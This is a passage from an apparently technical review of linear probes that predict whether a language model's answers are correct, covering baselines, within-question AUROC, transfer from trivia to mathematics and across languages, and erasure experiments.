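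The activation at the last token of the answer depends on what the model has written as well as on the prompt. An average over the whole answer can also reflect a mistake in the middle of a calculation that barely affects the last token's activation. But the average also reflects the model's wording, so the probe may pick up phrases that tend to accompany wrong answers, such as "the document does not say". *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) found that, on financial questions, averaging over the answer gave an AUROC 0.06 to 0.10 higher than using the last prompt token, across three models and two datasets.

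### From true statements to right answers

Early work with language models used statements that people or programs had written. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, not a linear probe, on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 71–83%, depending on the language model. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these classifiers on a larger model and added "not" to the test sentences. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Training on the original facts and negated sentences about companies raised it to only 53–60%. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that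 accompanied truth in the training sentences, rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, responded by training linear probes on statements together with their opposites, which made the probes generalise better.

In the two larger LLaMA 2 models, some of the new probes were trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", yet were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes were just detecting likely text. Among negated statements about cities, true ones tend to be less likely than false ones, because "The city of Paris is not in" leads a model to expect "France". Probes trained to detect likely text scored below chance on datasets like this. *Truth is Universal* (2024) treats the result as strong evidence for a linear representation of truth, provided that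 the training data include negations. But all the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments couldn't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Later studies mostly took on the harder task of predicting whether the model's own answer is correct, instead of whether a given statement is true. A false statement that pairs a city with a random country is easy to recognize for a model that has learned the right country. But a model has usually given its own wrong answers a high probability, so they are the errors it was least able to avoid. Later work also tests whether the activations reveal more than the model's outputs do.

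### Does a probe improve on cheaper signals?

One cheap signal is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, H is 0.33. If it gives each 50%, H is 0.69. Higher entropy means that the model is less certain which token comes next. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), which concerns medical questions, uses the average entropy over up to 20 generated tokens as a baseline for its probe. Other common baselines are P(True) and agreement between repeated samples.

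These signals need no training, but a probe is trained on hundreds of labelled examples. A fair comparison therefore uses the same labels for the baseline, for example by training a small classifier with the entropy as its input.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) made such a comparison in *Confidence Without Cause*, but their main probe predicts sensitivity to a shortcut, not correctness. They created 155 families of physics problems, each containing four versions of one problem that differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the irrelevant detail is the floor area of the laboratory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave that answer fell by almost two thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

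For each family, the researchers computed the largest fall in the log-probability of the right answer y relative to the original version x₀:

S = maxⱼ [log p(y | x₀) − log p(y | xⱼ)]

They called a family sensitive if S was at least 0.5, and trained the probe to predict that label from the activations at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions. A family can be sensitive even if all four answers are right, as in the kinetic energy example, or stable even if all four are wrong.

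On 135 families, the probe had an AUROC of 0.760 and the fitted entropy baseline had 0.727, a difference of 0.033. Mishra and colleagues repeatedly resampled the families with replacement, scoring both methods on each sample, and got a 95% interval for the difference of −0.074 to +0.141. The data are therefore compatible with the probe being clearly better or somewhat worse. If the true difference is 0.033, the interval would exclude zero only with about ten times as many families. They also chose the best of 28 layers without adjusting for that choice, which favours the probe because the entropy baseline had no layer to choose.

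Neither method was consistently better on other measures. The probe had a better Brier score (0.204 against 0.214) but a worse ECE (0.104 against 0.091). When each method wrongly flagged 10% of the stable families, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the entropy baseline missed 64%. A classifier based on the words of the prompt had an AUROC of only 0.651, so the probe would have looked much more useful if it had been compared only with that classifier.

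The researchers also tested a correctness probe in the same comparison, where it scored 0.766. They attribute this to an overlap between sensitivity and difficulty. After they removed the part of their main probe's score that correctness could explain, the remainder still had an AUROC of 0.738. Sensitivity therefore seems partly distinct from correctness, and the comparison with entropy might give a different result for a probe that predicts correctness.

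### Errors that the model repeats

Wang tested whether activations predict if an answer is correct, focusing on errors that easily computed signals are likely to miss. The questions came from the FinQA and TAT-QA datasets, which require a model to find figures in a company's financial reports and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change. Three models each answered every question once without random sampling. Wang then sampled eight more answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the original.

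On FinQA, when all eight samples agreed on an answer, it was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. These errors made up 5% to 19% of all answers, depending on the model. Agreement can't distinguish them from the correct answers in this group because it is 100% for both.

The probe was a logistic regression on activations averaged over the answer. Wang fixed the layer in advance at two thirds of the model's depth and kept all questions about the same document in one fold. The strongest output baseline was a trained classifier that combined three token-probability scores with P(True). The table gives AUROC on FinQA.

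| Answers | Model | Combined output signals | Probe before the answer | Probe over the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Qwen3 8B | 0.705 | 0.723 | 0.786 |
| All | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.749 | 0.684 | 0.764 |
| All | Gemma 2 9B | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.776 |
| Unanimous | Qwen3 8B | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Unanimous | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Unanimous | Gemma 2 9B | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

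Among unanimous answers, the probe over the whole answer led the combined signals by 0.11 to 0.16 and the best single signal by 0.13 to 0.15. The intervals for these leads all exclude zero. Across all answers, its lead was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.08. The difference is partly due to how Wang selected the unanimous group. Answers that a model always repeats tend to have high token probabilities, so selecting them removes much of the variation in probability that could help rank answers. But users also need another signal most for these answers.

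The probe was especially good at detecting calculations that used the right figures but reached the wrong result, and answers with the wrong sign. For these errors, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.81, while the combined output signals scored between 0.47 and 0.61. In a simulated review of Qwen's answers, checking the 20% that the probe ranked most suspicious would have caught 45% of errors, compared with 38% for the combined signals.

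These scores should be compared with simpler baselines rather than with chance. A probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights reached 0.625 in a smaller pilot, because even random layers preserve some information about the text. Averaged activations from the input layer, before any attention step, gave 0.67 to 0.70 over all FinQA answers, so the words of the answer predict correctness to some extent. Wang did not test a separate classifier on the answer's text.

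The probe's advantage is also less certain on TAT-QA. Among unanimous answers, it beat the best single signal by 0.06 to 0.12, but two of the three intervals include zero because each model gave only 44 to 74 wrong answers in this group. Over all TAT-QA answers, the probe and the combined signals were about equally good. For Llama, agreement between samples was better than the probe or the combined signals on both datasets, although it requires eight extra answers per question. A probe trained on one dataset lost much of its accuracy on the other.

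### Comparing activations with the visible text

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) includes a text classifier. The study mainly concerns Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The researcher trained a probe on activations from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the response, then tested it on 412 responses that had not yet stated an answer, only 45 of which turned out to be wrong.

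| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average and lowest token log-probability | 0.515 |
| Words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Activations | 0.758 |

The activations predicted correctness better than the word classifier did, by 0.118 (interval 0.032 to 0.206). Length can't explain the difference, because all the responses had the same length at this point. Token probabilities were almost useless, perhaps because responses often begin by restating the problem in predictable words.

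A word classifier is a fairly simple predictor, since it ignores word order and can't attempt the problem. The researcher concluded that, across questions, activations did not outperform every predictor that used only visible text. This fits the earlier argument that the text contains all the information in an activation. A probe's advantage is that a weighted sum takes much less compute than running a second model to judge the response.

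In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict whether a model's answer is correct from how its output responds to small changes in its final activations. They tested four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and MMLU-Pro exam questions. Compared with the strongest earlier method, AUROC rose by 6 percentage points and ECE fell by about 55%. The classifier uses the output's stability under these changes as well as the activations, so the gain doesn't show how well a linear probe could predict correctness from the activations alone.

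### Judging the question and judging the answer

A probe can get a high AUROC by detecting which questions a model tends to get right. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine of ten attempts and a hard question correctly in one of ten. A probe that detects only which question the model is answering would score every answer to the easy question 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1.

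| | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 9 |
| Probe's score for each answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Pooling all twenty answers gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 81 pairs, the right answer is to the easy question and the wrong one is to the hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In one pair it is the other way round, and the probe ranks them incorrectly. The other 18 pairs consist of two answers to the same question, which have the same score and count as half:

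pooled AUROC = (81 + ½ · 18) / 100 = 0.90

Within either question, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The probe is well calibrated and looks excellent on the pooled data, but it can't distinguish a right answer to the easy question from a wrong one.

Within-question AUROC measures this ability. Researchers collect several answers to each question, compute AUROC separately for every question that has at least one right and one wrong answer, and average the results:

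within-question AUROC = (1/Q) Σ_q AUROC_q

where Q is the number of such questions. A question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contributes nothing, because it has no pairs to rank.

A probe at the last prompt token always has a within-question AUROC of 0.5 because all answers to a prompt share the same activation at that token. The 0.881 for programming tasks therefore reflects only the task and the model's chances of solving it. In the financial study, too, most of the probe's lead among unanimous answers was present before the model started writing. For Llama, reading the whole answer raised AUROC only from 0.699 to 0.701. The gain was about 0.04 for the other two models, but with only one labelled answer per question, the study can't show whether that gain came from information about the answer or about the question's difficulty.

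The physics study provides a real example of pooling inflating a score. Mishra and colleagues tested a fixed probe on 15 families that they wrote after training it. In ten families, the versions express the same quantity in different units, such as 200 W and 0.2 kW, and eight of these families were sensitive. The other five contain an irrelevant quantity with the same units as the answer, and two were sensitive. The pooled AUROC was 0.820, but the AUROC was 0.688 for the first kind alone and 0.667 for the second.

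The probe correctly ranked 41 of the 50 pairs (10 × 5) of a sensitive and a stable family. When both families were of the same kind, it ranked 11 of 16 pairs correctly for one kind and 4 of 6 for the other. It ranked 26 of the 28 mixed pairs correctly, which it could do largely by giving higher scores to families with changed units, since these were more often sensitive. With so few families, all of these figures are imprecise, but the pooled figure of 41 of 50 clearly overstates how well the probe ranks families of the same kind.

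Which measure matters depends on the use. A probe that detects only difficulty can help a company choose risky questions to send to a human reviewer, but it can't help a system pick the best of ten programs generated for the same task, because the task's difficulty is the same for all ten.

### Ranking several attempts at one problem

The looped-model study found that, for two answers to the same question, activations still contained some signal about which was correct. Miglani and colleagues based their evaluation of diffusion language models on such comparisons.

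In their follow-up experiments, they also subtracted the average activation for a problem from the activation of each attempt at it. This removes anything the attempts share, including the problem's difficulty, so what remains can only reflect differences between the programs. But a system using the probe this way needs several attempts before it can score any of them.

Passing and failing programs may still differ in length or style. To test whether such differences explained the probe's results, the researchers made small changes to working code, such as replacing "<" with "<=". Some of the altered programs still passed their tests and others failed. The probe on a model called DiffuCoder distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another. These scores are lower than for ordinary attempts, but obvious differences in style can hardly explain them. The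 activations therefore seem to contain some information about the program itself as well as the problem.

The model's own confidence was about as informative. The table compares each probe with confidence scores on the same attempts.

| Model | Problems | Attempts | Probe | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffuCoder | 19 | 95 | 0.842 | 0.838 (token entropy) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 56 | 448 | 0.677 | 0.703 (log-probability) |

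Qwen2.5-Coder is an ordinary model that writes one token at a time. A different confidence score for DiffuCoder reached 0.798. This score measures how well the model predicts the finished program when its tokens are masked.

The DiffuCoder comparison is too small to show whether the probe or token entropy is better. With five attempts per problem, each problem has only four or six pairs of a passing and a failing program. Reversing the ranking of one pair changes the average over 19 problems by at least 1/(6 × 19), or about 0.009, which is twice the gap between the two methods.

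Miglani and colleagues also chose the layer using the test scores, which favours the probe. Its lead of 0.004 for DiffuCoder could easily disappear if they chose the layer using separate problems, and for Qwen2.5-Coder the probe was behind even with this advantage.

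## Does a correctness probe trained on factual questions work on mathematics?

A correctness probe trained on trivia works fairly well on other factual questions and on simple arithmetic, but does little better than chance on multi-step math problems. Researchers have to score each type of question separately to see this, because when they pool the types, a probe that can only tell knowledge questions from reasoning questions may look like a good correctness probe.

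### When question type passes for confidence

Question type can inflate a pooled AUROC in the same way as difficulty. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 knowledge items right but only 50 of 100 reasoning items, and a probe detects nothing but the type:

| | Right | Wrong | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge items | 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning items | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

The 140 right and 60 wrong answers make 8,400 pairs. The probe ranks 90 × 50 = 4,500 of them correctly and 50 × 10 = 500 incorrectly, and the other 3,400 are ties between items of the same type:

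AUROC = (4,500 + ½ · 3,400) / 8,400 = 0.74

The probe's ECE is also zero. Scoring each type separately removes the effect, because only the ties are left and both AUROCs are 0.5.

Scoring each type of question separately also shows why a probe fails on new questions. If the activations for mathematics problems all lie further along the probe's direction than those for trivia, the probe might give every mathematics answer about a 95% chance of being correct. It would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC within mathematics would not suffer, because the order of the scores would stay the same. An AUROC near 0.5 within mathematics, by contrast, means that the direction has little to do with which answers are right.

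### From trivia to word problems

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probe uses the activation at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. Its direction is the difference between the mean activation for questions the model got right and the mean for those it got wrong.

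The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose the layer and other TriviaQA questions to compute the direction. They then applied that direction unchanged to three other factual datasets, to simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") and to the word problems in GSM8K. All the questions were open-ended, so models couldn't gain much by guessing.

They compared the probe with the confidence that each model stated as a percentage, and with a text classifier. The classifier was a logistic regression trained on the same trivia as the probe. Its inputs were embeddings, vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes from the question's text. The table gives AUROC within each dataset, averaged over the six models, with the range for the probe.

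| Test questions | Probe | Range of the probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.734–0.826 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.680–0.825 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.732–0.880 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.586–0.770 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.782–0.858 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
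| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.499–0.601 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On factual questions, the probe ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all 24 comparisons. On other types of question, the main exception was Llama 3.3 70B on simple arithmetic, where stated confidence scored 0.913 and the probe scored 0.835. Several of the other stated-confidence scores are almost exactly 0.5, which would happen if a model gave nearly the same percentage every time.

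The text classifier is a harder test for the probe. It beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe was ahead in 17 of 18 comparisons on the other three factual datasets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's competence that the question's text lacks. However, the probe is a difference in means, while the text classifier is a logistic regression with 3,072 weights. A difference in means may transfer better whatever vectors it uses, so a fairer comparison would have used one on the text embeddings too.

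The probe ranked answers to simple arithmetic better than answers to trivia, so its failure on GSM8K doesn't fit the researchers' description of a gap between factual and arithmetic correctness. Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained classifier had the same pattern. The difficulty seems to lie in problems with several steps.

Familiarity could explain this. Among the birth years that Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein had the highest scores. Small sums are common in training text and large ones are rare, so a direction that distinguishes famous people from obscure ones might also rank sums. A word problem about clips or pencils uses only familiar words, however many steps the solution takes. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) supports part of this explanation. It found that a question's names and nouns alone predicted much of a model's success on factual questions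 and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They did not on GSM1K, a newer set in the style of GSM8K, where success depended on the structure of the problem.

The direction also separates questions that a model declines to answer. Replies such as "I don't know" scored lower than other wrong answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the direction reflects confidence. However, they had counted these replies as wrong when computing the direction, which may partly explain the separation.

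### A wrong threshold or a wrong ranking

The researchers also turned the direction into a classifier, with a threshold set on the training questions. These are the results for Ministral 8B:

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | Accuracy, trained on trivia | Accuracy, trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 0.844 | 76.4% | 83.0% |
| Countries of cities | 0.840 | 50.0% | 77.4% |
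| GSM8K | 0.578 | 50.2% | 67.1% |

These accuracies must give right and wrong answers equal weight. Otherwise, a classifier that gave every GSM8K answer the same label would score far from 50%, because the models got most of the problems wrong.

The trivia-trained classifier does no better than chance at classifying answers to either the city questions or the GSM8K math problems. It ranks the city answers well but uses the wrong threshold, so a new threshold would fix the problem there. On GSM8K, it ranks the answers poorly.

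The GSM8K activations contain a usable signal. Across the six models, probes trained on GSM8K were 65–67% accurate, not far below the 67–75% that trivia probes reached on trivia. Training probes on more trivia questions didn't improve their AUROC on GSM8K, which stayed near chance.

The choice of layer explains some of the failure. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction works best on trivia at layer 76 of 80, but its AUROC on GSM8K there is 0.499. At layer 32, its AUROC on GSM8K is 0.625. With the best GSM8K layer for each model, AUROC ranges from 0.548 to 0.678 across models. Choosing the layer on the test questions inflates these figures somewhat, but they suggest that some of the signal transfers.

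The models got only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems right, while the older Llama 3 8B got 49.0% in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Given these low scores, the models probably gave most answers without writing out their working. If so, a probe at the end of the question has to predict whether a model can do several steps at once, and the result may not apply to models that reason in writing.

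### Different signals for different skills

Orgad, Toker and colleagues had already argued in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that models have several signals of correctness, each tied to a skill. They let four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write freely, then trained logistic regression probes on activations at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. The table compares probes at these tokens with probes at the end of the question, for a set of mathematical word problems and for trivia.

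| Model | Questions | AUROC at the end of the question | AUROC at the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Trivia | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trivia | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mathematics | 0.72 | 0.95 |

Letting the probe read the answer as well as the question raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 for trivia and by 0.20 to 0.23 for mathematics. A model either has a fact stored or doesn't before it starts to write, but it can make a mistake at any step of a calculation. A probe that reads only the question would therefore miss much of the signal in mathematics, even if the same direction represented correctness for both question types.

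The researchers then trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. The datasets also covered common-sense reasoning, the sentiment of film reviews and questions about a supplied text. Most transfer scores were above 0.5. However, the researchers scored each probe as

max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so that a probe with a reversed ranking would also count. This measure can't fall below 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 is no evidence of transfer.

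Their stronger evidence comes from comparing transferred probes with a simple score, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The probes rarely beat this score, except when the two datasets require similar skills, such as recalling facts or common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that there is no universal signal. That doesn't quite follow, because a general signal of confidence could influence both the activations and the logits, so even a probe that transferred perfectly might not beat the logits. They also found that transfer between trivia and mathematics worked better in one direction than the other, which they could not explain.

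Later work confirms that transfer often fails, even between datasets that mainly concern facts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests probes trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their AUROC was only 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets covering science, common sense and claim checking. On HaluEval, a test for detecting made-up answers, it was 0.18 to 0.47, so the probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Under the formula above, 0.18 would have counted as 0.82. Probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. These results make it harder to attribute the GSM8K failure to mathematics, since changing the dataset can reduce performance as much even when the type of question stays the same.

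In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on several datasets at once raised the AUROC of Mistral 7B's probe by 0.42 on the science questions and 0.33 on the common-sense questions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar recovery in performance across five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical, and concludes that general and specialised directions coexist.

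A good score after joint training is weak evidence for a general direction, though. Suppose activations have two entries. For trivia, right answers are at (1, 0) and wrong ones at (−1, 0). For mathematics, right answers are at (0, 1) and wrong ones at (0, −1). Training a probe on trivia gives the direction (1, 0), which assigns every mathematics answer a score of 0, so the AUROC is 0.5. Joint training gives (1, 1), which ranks both types perfectly even though the two signals have nothing in common. That direction would fail on a third type of question whose signal was in a third entry. Joint training is therefore informative only when researchers test the probe on a type they left out. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also uses concept erasure to separate what all the types share from what is specific to one, which is better evidence than the joint scores.

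### Transfer within mathematics

Probes trained on mathematics transfer better to other mathematics. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) trains probes to detect errors in plain arithmetic, then applies them to calculations within longer written solutions. The probes were about 85% accurate there, nearly as accurate as probes trained on such solutions. The change between the two tasks is fairly small, since both involve the same kind of calculation.

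Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a larger one after studying forecasts. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to predict news events from a set of articles. On 302 questions with ten attempts each, the probe and the model's stated confidence had nearly the same AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, it was right only 70% of the time.

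This probe multiplies pairs of projected activations, averages the products over all tokens and fits a linear output to the result, so it isn't strictly linear. The researchers appear to have chosen its type, layer and position using scores on the test questions, which favours the probe. On sports and news questions from other sources, its ECE was still lower than that of the stated percentages, by 0.025 and 0.038 respectively. The two methods rank forecasts equally well, so the difference in ECE comes from scale, and rescaling the stated percentages might lower their ECE about as much.

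Probes also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did on two general-purpose models, with AUROCs of 0.768 versus 0.669 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 versus 0.691 for GLM-4.5-Air. Without the responses whose reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, the probe's lead was no longer clearly above zero for GLM-4.7-Flash, but it was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air.

For mathematics, the researchers trained new probes on 3,999 problems from MATH and tested them on 145 harder problems from the AIME and AMC competitions, with four attempts at each. The probes read activations at the last token before the final answer. The two models were the ordinary Qwen3-8B and a copy that the researchers had trained further to solve problems and state calibrated confidence.

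| Model | Measure | Probe | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AUROC | 0.894 | 0.752 (token probability) |
| Qwen3-8B | ECE | 0.083 | 0.270 (recalibrated token probability) |
| Calibration-trained copy | AUROC | 0.929 | 0.865 (token probability) |
| Calibration-trained copy | ECE | 0.143 | 0.125 (recalibrated stated confidence) |

Recalibration here means isotonic regression, which adjusts the confidence values to match observed accuracy without reversing their order. For the ordinary model, the probe was clearly better on both measures. For the copy, the probe ranked answers better, but recalibrated stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE.

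The AUROCs pool four competitions of unequal difficulty, so they may include the effect described at the start of this section. Suppose the model solved 20% of its 240 AIME attempts and 60% of its 340 AMC attempts. A probe that could only distinguish AIME from AMC would have an AUROC of 0.70. The alternatives could also benefit from this difference, so it need not explain the probe's lead. Separate scores for each competition would show whether it does. The limit of 3,000 tokens per response may also raise the probe's AUROC. If the limit cut off some attempts before an answer, the probe could classify them as failures because they were unfinished.

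### Transfer across languages

A change of language keeps the subject and the required skill the same, so it is a useful contrast to the change from trivia to mathematics. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained probes on answers to French questions and tested them on translations into five other languages. The questions came from MKQA, which consists of questions that people typed into a search engine, and from Global-MMLU, a set of translated exam questions that the researchers made open-ended. The probe takes a weighted average of the activations from all layers and learns the weights during training. These are the results for Qwen3 8B at the last token of the answer:

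| Test language | MKQA, AUROC | MKQA, ECE | Global-MMLU, AUROC | Global-MMLU, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Russian | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The probe's ranking transfers far better across languages than from trivia to GSM8K. On Russian exam questions, its AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for a probe trained on Russian, while ECE rose to 0.42, which is consistent with a shift in the scale of its scores. Transfer fails most clearly on Japanese MKQA questions, since a probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of 0.87.

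Kyriakou and colleagues tested every pair of languages and concluded that a probe's ranking gets worse with linguistic distance, while its calibration depends on how much the model's accuracy differs between the two languages. The French-trained probe's results don't fit the second conclusion well. On Global-MMLU, the model's accuracy was almost the same in Polish, Russian and Japanese (22–23%), yet the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.27 to 0.42. English differed most from French in accuracy but had one of the lower ECEs.

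### One signal or several?

These results allow two readings. On the first, activations contain one signal of correctness, c, which the probe reads on a different scale for each type of question k:

score = aₖ·c + dₖ, with aₖ > 0

A probe trained on one type of question would then rank answers to every other type as well as a newly trained probe does, and researchers would only need to adjust two numbers to calibrate it. The results for cities and for most languages come close to this.

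On GSM8K and HaluEval, transferred probes rank answers poorly or in reverse, while newly trained probes work. No positive aₖ can produce this pattern, so the second reading, that there are several partly overlapping signals, fits the evidence better. A direction computed from trivia might combine a general signal with a signal for how familiar the names are, and the latter would only add noise on word problems.

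Any correctness signal shared by factual and mathematical questions might be difficulty, which probes can detect in activations. *Masked by Consensus* compares how well a model's success can be predicted by probes on its own activations and by probes on another model's. For factual questions, the model's own activations were better predictors. On MATH, neither was consistently better, and on GSM1K the other model's activations were usually better. This suggests that a probe for mathematics mostly detects which problems are hard for any model, while a probe for facts also detects what a particular model knows.

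To distinguish the two readings, researchers would need knowledge and reasoning items matched in format, topic and difficulty, with activations from the same layer and from the token that states the answer. They would train one probe on each set and compare the probes' AUROCs on new reasoning items. If the reasoning probe reached 0.85, and the knowledge probe came as close to that score as a probe trained on other reasoning items did, the result would favour a single signal. An AUROC of 0.5 for the knowledge probe would mean that its direction does no better than chance on reasoning items.

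A score in between, such as 0.65, could come from overlapping signals or from a poorly estimated direction. Researchers could help separate these explanations by erasing the linearly readable signal of correctness on knowledge items from all activations, then training a new probe on the reasoning items. If both kinds of item share a single signal, the new probe's score should fall to about 0.5. If it stayed well above that, the activations would contain a signal of correct reasoning that the knowledge items don't share.

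## Does the model use what a probe finds?

A probe can find a property in a model's activations even if that property has no effect on the model's output. Steering, ablation and patching change the activations while the model runs, so they give better evidence that the model uses a property than a probe's accuracy does, but their results can also be misleading.

### A network that ignores one of its features

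Take a small network whose input has two features, a and b, each either 1 or −1. Its activation is

h = (a + b, a − b)

and its output is y = ½h₁ + ½h₂, which always equals a because b cancels out.

| a | b | Activation | Probe for a: h₁ + h₂ | Probe for b: h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 | −1 |
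| −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Both linear probes are right every time. Ablating the direction (1, −1), which the probe for b uses, turns each activation into (a, a), and the output is still a. Ablating (1, 1) leaves (b, −b), and the output is 0 for every input. If b stood for question type, a researcher could correctly report a perfect probe for question type, even though removing that information would not change the network's answers.

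Such leftovers are likely in a transformer, where information can stay in the residual stream after the model has finished with it.

### Properties that a task doesn't require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which the property they later probed for could not help. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a large dataset for this task, the researchers kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense was then the same in every example, so it could not help a network choose an answer. They trained other networks on equally many pairs of mixed tense, then probed both kinds for tense. They did the same for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. These are the probes' accuracies for one type of recurrent network, an older design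 than the transformer:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Chance accuracy is 50%. The probes, which had one hidden layer, could not have succeeded by memorising individual words, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not appear in the training sentences.

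Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a separate task. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, whether or not tense had varied in training. Pretraining gives today's language models far more information to start with, including information about many properties that any particular question doesn't require.

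Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes identified the strings containing a c with accuracy well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less of this information. These experiments show that a task didn't require a property, but the researchers did not remove it from the activations to test whether the networks' answers depended on it.

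### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took that step with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property such as part of speech, then removed the directions it used. For a single direction w, this means computing

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

The researchers trained a new classifier on the remaining activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a classifier did barely better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then predicted words from its last-layer activations with those directions removed. As a control, the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were in its input.

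| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
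| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words. Erasing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy far more than random removal did, and the errors were of the expected kind. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and BERT replaced "and" with words such as "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%.

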